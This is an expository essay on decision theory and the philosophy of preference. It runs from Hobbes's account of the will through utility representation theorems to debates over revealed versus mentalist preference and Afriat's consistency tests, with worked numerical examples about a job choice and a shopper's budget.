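# Modelling choice as the outcome of deliberation: final preference and the limits of utility-based models

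## Deliberation, preference, utility and choice

Deliberation is the process of considering the features of one's options to decide what to do. A woman choosing between jobs deliberates when she compares the salaries, imagines the commutes, calls a friend who used to work at one of the companies, and changes her mind. Decision theory, the formal study of choice that philosophers share with economists and statisticians, mostly leaves that process out. Its models represent what she believes, how she ranks the possible outcomes, and the act she performs. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the subject to the questions of how one ought to act and what an action reveals about the mind of the person acting. The same mathematics applies to both questions, which is convenient but often causes confusion.

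Economists leave deliberation out on purpose. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, points out that the word "choice" can mean either the deliberating or the action that comes out of it, and that economists mean the action. In their standard model, constraints and beliefs fix which actions an agent thinks it can take, and the agent takes whichever of these stands highest in a ranking it already has. ("Agent" is the field's word for anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.)

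### Hobbes's last appetite

Thomas Hobbes gives an older account of choice, centred on deliberation, in chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651). When a person considers doing something, appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about it alternate in the mind as its good and bad consequences occur to them. Deliberation is the whole series of these, until the person either does the thing or concludes that it is impossible. Hobbes connects the word to "liberty", because deliberating ends the liberty the person had to do the thing or not. He defines the will as "the last appetite in deliberating", the one immediately before the act, rather than as a separate faculty that makes the decision.

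Hobbes identifies the will with the last appetite in deliberation, rather than the strongest or the best considered. If earlier appetites could make an action voluntary, then by the same reasoning earlier aversions would make it involuntary, and anyone who had wavered would have acted both voluntarily and involuntarily. So Hobbes counts the earlier appetites as mere inclinations. He also rejects the scholastic definition of the will as a rational appetite, because it implies that nobody could voluntarily act against reason, which people plainly do. Animals deliberate too on this account, since their appetites also alternate.

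In modern terms, Hobbes's will is a *last preference*, the preference an agent has when deliberation stops and the agent acts. This definition depends only on timing, so a last preference may result from a month of careful thought or from poor sleep the night before.

In the same chapter, however, Hobbes also says that the appetites in deliberation come from foresight of a long chain of consequences, which very few people can see to the end of. If the good exceeds the evil as far as someone can see, the whole chain is an apparent good. The person with the widest and surest view of consequences deliberates best. Hobbes gives no numbers or probabilities, but he is recognisably describing a weighing of outcomes. Modern decision theory can be read as an elaboration of this account that replaces the sequence of alternating appetites with a single ranking, and the last appetite with the top of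 that ranking.

### Options, outcomes, beliefs and preferences

Mira can keep her current job, accept a post at a museum or join a start-up that some friends are founding. The actions she can choose are her *options*. An *outcome* is a possible result of an option. Suppose keeping her job and taking the museum post each have one outcome, while joining the start-up has two, because the company may succeed or fail. Mira does not control whether it succeeds, and decision theorists call such a feature of the world a *state*. Since the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954, they have usually set out a decision as a table, with a row for each action, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. Johanna Thoma introduces this layout with the example of deciding whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy.

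The model represents Mira's *beliefs* as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 for how likely she thinks each state is. Her beliefs also determine what she treats as an option. Hobbes noticed that people do not deliberate about what they think is impossible, but may well deliberate in vain about something impossible that they think they can do.

*Preference* is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". One can want a single thing, but a preference needs two. Theorists usually start from weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. The other relations follow from it:

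- The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- The agent is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when both hold.

The theory relies mainly on two conditions on this relation. One is *completeness*, which requires that for any two alternatives x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. An agent with complete preferences therefore either prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them. Indifference is different from having no ranking. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) may have no ranking of the two, rather than think them equally bad. Some decisions also don't require a full ranking. Someone who knows which of five objects is best can choose it without comparing the other four with each other.

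*Transitivity* requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Preferences over a row of a thousand cups of coffee can violate it. The first cup has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who likes coffee without sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

### From a ranking to numbers

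Until the end of the nineteenth century, economists largely thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and held that people preferred one thing to another because it gave them more pleasure. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with comparisons of more and less. Preference, rather than utility, became the basic notion, and a *utility function* became an assignment of numbers to options or outcomes that reproduces a preference ranking: u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

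Hausman illustrates this with Jill, who lists her alternatives on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and any between which she is indifferent on the same row. Her preferences are complete, so every alternative has a place on the list, and transitive, so none has to appear on two rows. She can then assign the rows any numbers that give higher rows higher values, such as 4, 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 7, 6, −2 from top to bottom. Any such numbering is an *ordinal utility* function.

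By the simplest *representation theorem*, a utility function that reproduces a ranking of finitely many alternatives exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Infinite sets need a further technical condition. No utility function can represent a cycle, because an agent who strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible. Nor can a utility function represent a ranking that leaves two alternatives uncompared, because one of any two real numbers is always at least as large as the other.

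Ordinal numbers are enough when Mira knows what each option will bring. They fail her as soon as she is unsure. The usual rule for that case is to rank options by *expected utility*, an average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

Suppose Mira ranks four outcomes from best to worst: the start-up succeeding, the museum, staying put, and the start-up failing. If we number them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the start-up has a 0.6 chance of success, its average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, which is less than the museum's 3. If we instead number them 10, 3, 2 and 1, the order is the same, but the start-up's average is now 6.4, well above the museum's 3. Nothing about Mira has changed, so we can't learn anything about her from averages of ordinal numbers.

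Mira needs a scale on which the distances mean something. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to construct one from preferences among gambles. We set the ends of the scale arbitrarily, say 100 for the start-up succeeding and 20 for its failing. We then ask Mira what chance of success would make a gamble between those two outcomes exactly as good, to her, as the museum post for certain. If she answers 0.5, the museum's utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If staying put is as good to her as the gamble with a 0.3125 chance of success, its utility is 45. Setting the ends at 1 and 0 instead would put the museum at 0.5 and staying put at 0.3125, but it would represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can represent the same temperature.

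Why should anyone rank gambles by their averages, though? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a second representation theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full. To completeness and transitivity they added two conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. (Without this, the question put to Mira might have no answer.)
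- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. This function is unique up to a change of scale, meaning that any other such function has the form a·u + b, with a positive. Savage went further and derived both a utility function and a probability function from preferences among acts alone, without assuming any probabilities at the start. The probability function represents the agent's beliefs.

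Each person has their own scale, so if a colleague of Mira's also puts the museum at 60, the two of them don't necessarily want it equally. One person's options might range from torment to a dream come true, while the other's range only from very bad to bad.

### What the theorems leave open

A representation theorem shows that a ranking which meets certain conditions can be represented by numbers. It does not show that the agent has those numbers in mind, calculates with them, or pursues something called utility. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory*, maximising expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not a procedure itself. Rational agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility, and they may never have heard of it. Hausman similarly argues that if Jill picks a banana over an apple, the higher number assigned to the banana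 records her preference but is not the reason for it.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representing an agent as having certain beliefs and desires does not show that the agent has them. A cash machine, they remark, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences (here, his dispositions to act) stay the same. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he remains disposed to keep her safe. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

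Meacham and Weisberg anticipate the objection that no such Holmes could exist because a psychological law ties what people believe and want to what they are disposed to do. They answer that there may be such a law, but it would be an extra assumption that needs its own evidence, which the theorem does not supply. This seems right, and it matters for modelling deliberation because a utility function may fit every choice a person makes without showing how the person arrived at any of them.

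### Mira's choice

With the utilities in hand, Mira's decision is a small calculation.

| Option | If the start-up succeeds | If it fails | Expected utility at 0.4 chance of success | Expected utility at 0.6 chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum post | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Start-up | 100 | 20 | 52 | 68 |
| Stay put | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

At first she gives the company a 0.4 chance of success. Joining it is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and the museum comes first. A week later she hears that a large customer has signed, and she raises the chance to 0.6. The start-up is now worth 68 and comes first. In general, it is worth 20 + 80p, where p is the chance of success, so it ranks above staying put when p exceeds 0.3125 and above the museum when p exceeds 0.5.

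Her ranking of the actions has changed, but she likes each of the outcomes (success, the museum, her present job and failure) exactly as much as she did before. Hausman calls a preference among the actions open to an agent a *final preference*. In this model, final preferences are derived from beliefs together with preferences among outcomes.

A final preference here is the one that follows from a person's beliefs and utilities at a given time, so it need not be the last one she has. Mira had a final preference for the museum during the first week and one for the start-up during the second, and she may have several more before she signs anything. The preference she acts on may also differ from the one the calculation yields. Suppose that on the evening before the deadline, still believing in the 0.6, she gets frightened and signs with the museum. Her last preference, in Hobbes's sense, was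 for the museum, but the final preference derived from her beliefs and utilities was for the start-up. A modeller can't tell from the numbers alone whether she acted against her ranking, the fright changed the ranking at the last minute, or the table left out something she cared about, such as being able to sleep.

A modeller has to settle whether Mira's ranking is a judgement she makes or a pattern in what she does and would do. The modeller also has to consider where the ranking comes from, since the calculation starts from four utilities and a probability that somebody had to arrive at. Hausman (2012), in *Constructing Preferences*, calls preferences the end of "a complicated and largely untold story", in which agents have to identify their alternatives, trace what each might lead to and weigh what counts for and against it. He argues that an economist who simply took preferences among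 actions as given could say little about behaviour beyond the fact that people choose what they prefer. Mira's fright also suggests that choice may not follow the ranking, and at exactly p = 0.5 the museum and the start-up tie at 60, so the ranking does not single out an action.

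## Deciding whether a preference is a judgement or a pattern of choice

Mira signed with the museum rather than the start-up. One modeller concludes that she preferred the museum, since she chose it. Another talks to her, learns that she still thought the start-up was the better bet when she signed, and concludes that she preferred the start-up but was afraid to choose it. The modellers agree about everything Mira did and said, so they are disagreeing about what "prefer" means.

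On the *behavioural* reading, which economists usually call revealed preference theory, a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. The *mentalist* reading takes it to be a state of mind that, together with beliefs, brings the choice about. Ordinary speech does little to decide between them. Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that we find out what people prefer by asking which thing they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. The three answers usually agree, so nobody has to say which one counts, but in Mira's case they may differ.

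### Samuelson's programme and Sen's two meanings

The behavioural reading goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who tried in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Pareto had already replaced pleasure with preference, but nobody could observe a preference either. Samuelson started from choices and put one restriction on them. Someone who chooses batch A of goods when she could have had batch B does not also choose B when she could have had A. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger restriction has the same consequences for demand as ordinal utility theory, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

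Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, points out that economists have understood the revealed preference programme in a radical and a moderate way. Radicals hold that preferences are choices. Moderates hold that choices are evidence of preferences, which better fits the word "revealed", introduced by Samuelson only in 1948. Hardly anyone objects to the moderate version, but a modeller who accepts it still has to say what the choices are evidence of.

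In 1977, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that his colleagues used "preference" to mean both being better off and being chosen. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects both meanings. The first is easy to reject. Abigail may, without contradiction, prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. The argument against defining preference as choice is longer and depends on what economists need preferences for.

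### Hausman's five axioms

Hausman starts from what economists assume when they explain choices, and asks what sort of thing could satisfy those assumptions. He finds five. Two are completeness and transitivity, the only ones that textbooks usually present as axioms. The others are:

- Context independence: the ranking of two alternatives does not depend on the setting or on what else is available.
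- Stability: preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist wants to explain.
- Choice determination: an agent never chooses an alternative while knowing of a feasible one that she prefers, and if she prefers one feasible alternative to all the others, she chooses it.

The five axioms limit what a preference could be, but they do not define preference, since an incomplete ranking is still a ranking of preferences.

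Hausman's argument relies mainly on choice determination. If Mira's preferences, together with her beliefs and constraints, determine what she does, they must be able to move her to act and must take into account everything that sways her. Suppose she ranked the jobs by salary and interest, left out a promise to her friends, and then joined the start-up because of that promise. Her ranking would not have determined her choice. So the ranking has to be *total*, which Hausman contrasts with partial. A ranking of jobs by how much Mira would enjoy them is partial, unless enjoyment is all she cares about. Preferences are comparative because they are complete and transitive, and subjective because they rank the alternatives as the agent understands them. Hausman therefore calls preferences *total subjective comparative evaluations*.

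The economic sense of "prefer" differs from the everyday one, in which people say that they would prefer to stay in bed but have promised to get up. In economics, Hausman (2011) writes in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices". In this sense, someone who gets up to keep a promise prefers to get up.

A total ranking need not be a careful one. Parts of it may rest on whim or ignorance, and it may collapse as soon as the agent thinks harder. But Hausman finds it hard to see how anyone without a remarkably finely tuned gut could have a complete and transitive ranking of everything, other than by weighing a great many considerations against each other beforehand. He concludes that people don't have such rankings. The axioms are idealisations, which come close to the truth when, for example, a buyer chooses from a short list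 of cars. (Context independence makes matters harder still, because it affects how finely the modeller must describe the options.)

The model implies that Mira ranked the museum first by the time she signed. Either the fright affected her choice by changing her ranking, or the axiom of choice determination did not hold for her that evening. Hausman accepts that this axiom sometimes fails, for instance when people take something good enough and pass over something better, but the model cannot represent such cases.

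### Why choosing is not the same as preferring

Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio and believes both are open. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that both men prefer Bella Napoli, and would be wrong about Tony. Guala uses the example to show that preferences cannot correspond one to one with choices unless everyone has perfect information, as Samuelson had assumed.

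Mira's figures show the same thing. She values the museum at 60 and gives the start-up a 0.4 chance of success, so she takes the museum. Someone who gave the start-up a 0.6 chance, making it worth 68, and valued the museum at 70 would also take the museum.

Adding beliefs to the model is the obvious repair, but it requires the modeller to find out what people believe, which can be inferred from behaviour only if the modeller already knows what those people prefer. For example, we need to know that Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better before we can treat his walking past it as evidence that he thinks it is closed. A behaviourist who wants to do without mental states altogether therefore has no known preferences from which to infer beliefs.

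Another difficulty, besides false belief, is that agents have preferences among things they never get to choose. In a game where one player moves and another then picks between two outcomes, the first player has to know which outcome would be better for her, although she will never choose between them. Mira's calculation likewise needs the start-up's success to rank above its failure, though nobody is offering her that choice. Hausman adds the case of voters. A preference about who wins usually explains a person's vote, but no single voter decides who wins. Past votes between P and Q help to predict a vote between R and S only if we can learn something from them about the policies and personalities the voter likes.

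If preferences covered only the immediate objects of choice, explanations of choices would also become trivial, since we would always explain David's choice of x by saying that he preferred it to the other options.

Most defenders of the behavioural reading therefore speak of what an agent *would* choose. Hausman thinks they have to, because definitions based on actual choices fail for anyone who has never faced the choice. If preferring toast to bran flakes means having chosen it over them, a person who has never had to decide between the two does not prefer toast. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, she prefers each to the other. Defining preference by hypothetical choice avoids this problem, but a claim about what she would choose is a prediction, and what makes it true must be her present disposition to choose toast if she came to believe that she could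 have either. Hausman holds that such a disposition, which depends on a belief, is a mentalist preference.

### Admitting beliefs but not motives

In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that modellers need to consider an agent's beliefs, but only when describing the options. Tony believed that he had only one restaurant to go to, so we can't infer from his choice how he ranks the two. Thoma proposes that a modeller should describe options consistently with what the agent believes about them, and should include any feature the agent perceives if its presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. Preference is then still choice between options described in this way, and the modeller makes no claim about what moves the agent to choose.

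Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Both chose to eat at Bella Napoli, but only Vincent could have eaten at Vesuvio instead, and nobody could observe that difference by watching them. This would have troubled the original behaviourists, but it should trouble Thoma less. She is drawn to revealed preference theory because it lets her leave the mental causes of choice out of the model, not because she distrusts what can't be observed.

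Another objection to her rule for including features seems only partly successful. If a feature changes what someone chooses, presumably it does so because they care about it, so a list of such features is a list of what their preferences respond to. By watching a woman on days with and without important meetings, a modeller can discover that meetings affect what she drinks without knowing why. But Mira has never worked at a museum or a start-up, so a modeller has no past choices of that kind to consult and has to form a view of what she cares about to work out which features of these jobs will matter to her.

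### Choosing without forming a ranking

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also argues that deliberation may end in a choice without first producing a preference. She imagines a woman who likes the taste of coffee more than the taste of tea, but who also likes to be calm for important meetings. One morning when she has no meeting, she is half asleep and makes coffee, thinking of little else. If she had had a meeting, she would have remembered that she wanted to be calm and made tea. Her choices are consistent, and she acts for a reason. But a total ranking would have to compare coffee and tea on a morning when she has no meeting, she is not running late and there is enough coffee left for her flatmate, and she has never formed an attitude to anything so specific.

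A mentalist might answer that some unconscious weighing must have gone on, or she would not have switched to tea on the day of a meeting. Thoma is willing to grant this but denies that adding a ranking between the weighing and the choice explains anything more, since the weighing could produce the choice directly.

She also thinks we wouldn't lose a good explanation by giving up the ranking. If a child swaps one picture card for another and we ask why, the answer "because I preferred it" sounds like mockery. We wanted to know whether the card was prettier, completed a set or helped in a game. Particular likings like these explain the swap, and a modeller can infer them from a pattern of choices as safely as from mental rankings.

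In 1973, Sen used a similar case for the opposite purpose, telling an audience he doubted they had chosen their chairs by carefully calculating the pros and cons of each vacant one. He saw this as a reason against inferring preferences from choices, because doing so credits people with comparisons they never made. Thoma replies that such choices can be intentional and perfectly sensible, and that a theory of choice should cover them.

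Some mentalists would say that the coffee drinker does have a preference, because they don't think a preference has to be conscious. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. The whole mechanism that leads to coffee on quiet mornings, including the part that would have brought a meeting to mind, could then count as her preference. A modeller who had seen her only on quiet mornings could give her a utility function that always puts coffee above tea, which would fit everything she had done so far but be a false account of the mechanism. A behaviourist who counts what she would have chosen can also call it false, so the example supports functionalism less than it first seems to. But functionalism does make it possible to investigate the mechanism by means other than collecting more choices.

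If Thoma is right, people make a great many choices by weighing their options and acting, without forming a final preference that a modeller could describe. She allows that people who deliberate thoroughly may rank fully described options, but thinks such choices are too narrow a class to matter much for a general theory of choice. They matter most, however, to anyone modelling deliberation. Mira, who thought about her options for weeks, plausibly had a ranking of them.

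### Explaining a choice by a pattern

If a preference is a choice, explaining the choice by the preference seems circular. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On the *unificationist* view, we explain something by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many other things. Saying that Mira prefers safety may only describe her choices, but it connects her choice of job with her choice of mortgage. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 when he wrote that a map of England explains the terrain, even though its makers had only the terrain to go on.

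In *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2024) argues that behavioural preferences can give causal explanations. She says they explain well when many different inner workings could produce the same behaviour, when one cannot separate the agent's preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when the environment is itself a significant cause.

The appeal to patterns answers the charge of circularity, since a pattern is more than any one of its instances, but it does not show that one choice in the pattern causes another. Suppose someone reaches for coffee, but a friend jogs her arm and she picks up the tea. If she is then offered a ticket that wins coffee on heads and another that wins tea on heads, she will still want the coffee ticket, because the friend did not change whatever lies behind both choices. An economist who wants to know how a million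 shoppers will respond to a higher price can often ignore what lies behind their choices, but a model of deliberation has to represent it.

### Doing without a definition

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) thinks that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference of the kind Hausman seeks, although he grants that Hausman has supplied a useful model of the theory. He also reads Hausman as saying that people form preferences by exhaustively comparing the relevant considerations, and objects that economists assume no such process and that cognitive science counts against it.

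Hausman replies that he never held this, though he admits that some of his wording invited it. He explains that he calls preferences evaluations only in the sense that they are rankings that influence choice, whatever their source. This removes much of the disagreement. It also means that a total comparative evaluation is a judgement only in a thin sense, since it might come from a month's reflection or from habit. Hausman now describes treating preferences as total as a modelling choice. It suits many of economists' purposes, but he calls it "a very poor choice if one wants to understand the processes of deliberation". That seems right, because Mira's ambition and her fear of failure may conflict for weeks, and a total ranking records only the result.

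Angner has a point that the mathematics doesn't need a definition of "preference", since the representation theorems hold whatever the word means. But a modeller who has both Mira's signature and her statement that the start-up was the better bet must decide, without help from the theorems, which of them is evidence of her preference.

### Evidence and what it is evidence of

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called mindless economics. They held that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them. The evidence available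 to a science also changes, as it did when physicists learned to detect particles that had once been purely theoretical. Economists have no reason in principle to refuse to consider what people say, or how their bodies and brains respond.

Dietrich and List also give a positive argument for mentalism. They recommend deciding what exists in a domain by asking which entities must exist for our best theory of it to be true. Physicists were committed to the existence of the Higgs boson in this way before anyone had detected it. Our best theories of choice ascribe beliefs and preferences to people, so we should provisionally accept that people have them. This does not require explaining choices in terms of brain processes, which they think is the wrong level of explanation for economics.

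The strength of this argument depends on whether the best theory of choice needs mental preferences, and Thoma denies that it does. We also shouldn't treat everything in a successful theory as real. For example, the 60 assigned to the museum in Mira's table depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and Dietrich and List note that there may be no fact about which of the equivalent utility functions is the right one.

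Evidence other than choices can help show what someone prefers. Guala describes two neighbours who give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else gave. Tony gives nothing because he expects that nobody else will, and he regrets that the fair won't take place. His regret is a reason to expect that he would contribute if others did. A modeller who accepted only choices as evidence couldn't tell the two men apart until their behaviour changed.

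### Committees, animals and robots

Guala thinks that preferences are *belief-dependent dispositions*, and that they are neither choices nor, in general, mental states. Something has a disposition if it will behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt will dissolve when put in water. For preferences, the circumstances include what the agent believes. Different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, once because he felt nauseous, once because he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the last time out of habit. He had the same preference each time, though he deliberated only once.

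Some of these mechanisms are not psychological at all. Guala imagines a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's ranking is cyclic even though no member's is. The voting rule produces the cycle, so the way to remove it is to change the rule. Biologists ascribe preferences to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when given electric shocks. Researchers have begun to ascribe preferences to language models too. Guala suggests the slogan "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

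Hausman finds this argument compelling. He accepts that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, and that these will have different causes from human preferences. His mentalism therefore covers only human preferences, and he concedes that it is less general than a view that identifies preferences with choices.

Dispositions also have a limit, because they can help us predict a choice without explaining it. Guala illustrates this with Molière's joke that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If we say that Mira is disposed to take the safer of two jobs, we may predict her choice correctly and still not know how she reached it.

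### Trivial or false

Hobbes's account of the will suggests the simple law that agents choose what they last prefer. Whether this law is useful depends on what a last preference is.

If a last preference is whatever comes immediately before the act, or whatever the act reveals, the law cannot fail. Mira signed with the museum, so she last preferred the museum. If she had thrown both contracts away, we would say she last preferred to do that. If a last preference is instead a judgement reached by deliberating, the law has content but seems to have exceptions. Mira may have judged the start-up better and signed with the museum anyway. People also act out of habit without judging anything, or settle for the first option that is good enough. And, as the economist Michael Mandler has emphasised, people who cannot rank two options may still have to choose one.

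| What a last preference is | Mira's last preference | What would show that the law is false |
|---|---|---|
| What the act reveals | The museum | Nothing |
| A total comparative evaluation that determines choice | The museum, so the fright changed her ranking | Nothing in a single choice |
| A judgement reached by deliberation | The start-up, if she still judged it best | A choice that goes against the judgement |

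Treating Hobbes's appetites as feelings, which exist whether or not anybody acts on them, is not enough to keep the law from being trivial. We also need a way to detect them apart from the act, such as asking Mira what she wants just before she signs. The law may then be false, because her answer could be evidence that she signed against her final preference. We can rule that out by always trusting the signature over her answer, but that makes the law trivial again.

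Hausman has a better reply, although it defends a different claim. He does not treat the totality of preferences as a hypothesis to test, so on his view, saying that someone chose what she preferred tells us very little about a single choice. The content comes from the link between final preferences and what lies behind them. Mira's answers about gambles, together with the chance she gives the start-up, imply that she should join it. When she signs with the museum instead, some part of the model must be wrong, whether her answers, the probability or the rule for combining them.

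This works only if the modeller does not adjust the figures after seeing her choice. If he decides, once she has signed, that the museum also offers peace of mind worth another 10, its total rises from 60 to 70, above the start-up's 68, and the model fits her choice again. But he would have found a similar adjustment whatever she had chosen. To learn anything from the new figure, he would have to use it to predict another of her choices.

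Behaviourists can avoid triviality in a similar way, because they can use a ranking fitted to many past choices to predict the next one. But they cannot use the pattern to explain what happened at one particular moment. If a woman who generally chooses risky jobs once takes a job at a museum, the pattern will not show whether she changed her preference or acted against it.

The dilemma is therefore an objection to the law about last preferences, but not to either reading of preference. A modeller of deliberation does best to take the reading on which the law can be false, and to treat the law as a rough generalisation about people who have thought about what to do. That means recording the judgement separately from the choice, for instance by asking for a ranking before the agent acts. But Thoma cites evidence that people who report preferences between options described in any detail typically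 construct them on the spot, so Mira may form a ranking only because she is asked for one.

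## Describing the options and testing choices for consistency

Suppose Mira's modeller cannot ask her for a ranking and has only her choices. He can recover a ranking from them if they are consistent with one another and he has described her options correctly. She signed with the museum when she could have had the start-up or her present job, so the museum ranks first. He can't tell how she ranks the other two until he learns what she would have done if the museum had withdrawn its offer.

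### Recovering a ranking from choices

If there are only a few options and the subject is patient, a modeller could offer her every possible menu and record what she chooses from each. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state a necessary and sufficient condition for a ranking to explain all her choices: if the option she chooses from a menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, she chooses it from the smaller menu too. To allow for ties, let C(A) be the set of options she is willing to choose from menu A. The condition then becomes a general form of the weak axiom that Samuelson proposed for shoppers: if a and b are on both menus A and B, a is in C(A), and b is in C(B), then a is also in C(B).

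A modeller usually sees choices from only a few menus, and many rankings usually fit them. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out that complete indifference fits any set of choices, since an indifferent person could have chosen anything. The modeller therefore has to assume something about the ranking. The paper assumes that slight changes to two alternatives can always turn a weak preference between them into a strict one. If someone weakly prefers x to y, she strictly prefers some x′ very close to x to some y′ very close to y. Given this and some technical conditions, the rankings that fit a person's choices between pairs converge on her own ranking as the number of choices grows. The method also works if the chooser makes mistakes, as long as she picks the better alternative more than half the time. The modeller then looks for the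 ranking that disagrees with the fewest choices.

### A buyer with 12 to spend

In a shop, the menu is everything the buyer can afford. Economists usually assume that buyers prefer more to less, which rules out complete indifference. If a buyer takes bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase directly reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost strictly less, x must be strictly better, because the buyer could have had y and spent the change on something extra. Two axioms use these comparisons:

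- The *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if one purchase directly reveals x to be at least as good as a different bundle y, no other purchase directly reveals y to be at least as good as x.
- The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*: if a chain of such comparisons leads from x down to y, the buyer never takes y when x would have cost strictly less.

The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss a cycle of three or more. It also counts a buyer as inconsistent if they are indifferent between two equally expensive bundles and buy each once. The generalized axiom rules out the longer cycles and allows such ties.

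By Afriat's theorem of 1967, a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if there is a utility function, always higher for more goods, under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. This function can always be continuous and concave (roughly, have diminishing returns), so no such list could show that a consistent buyer lacks diminishing returns.

Now take a buyer who has 12 to spend on two goods and goes shopping twice.

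| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Bundle bought on the other trip | Its cost at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 5) | 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 12 | (5, 2) | 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 |
| (2, 1) | (5, 2) | 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12 | (2, 5) | 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9 |

On each trip the buyer could have bought the other bundle for 9 and had 3 left over. The first purchase implies that (2, 5) is strictly better than (5, 2), and the second implies the reverse. The choices violate both axioms, and no increasing utility function fits them.

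Afriat also proposed the *critical cost efficiency index* to measure how serious such a conflict is. The modeller shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and counts another bundle as an alternative only if it fits within the smaller budget. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no conflict remains. Here the buyer spent 12 each time and each rejected bundle cost 9, so the conflict lasts while 12e is greater than 9 and disappears at e = 9/12 = 0.75.

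If the buyer has a stable ranking, an index of 0.75 means that they wasted at least a quarter of the budget on one of the two trips, though the index doesn't show which. If (2, 5) is at least as good as (5, 2), the buyer spent 12 on the second trip when 9 would have bought something at least as good. If (5, 2) is better, the same is true of the first trip. The index is not the share of choices that were consistent, and one large inconsistency in a long record can lower it substantially.

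A perfect score of 1 may also be weak evidence of consistency, because choices can conflict only when the budgets cross. If the buyer had been richer on the second trip and prices had stayed the same, no two purchases that used up the whole budget could have conflicted.

### The last apple

We can describe the buyer's two purchases by price instead of by good. On each trip, the buyer bought five units of the more expensive good and two of the cheaper one. For someone who likes expensive things because they are expensive, these purchases are the same, so they are consistent.

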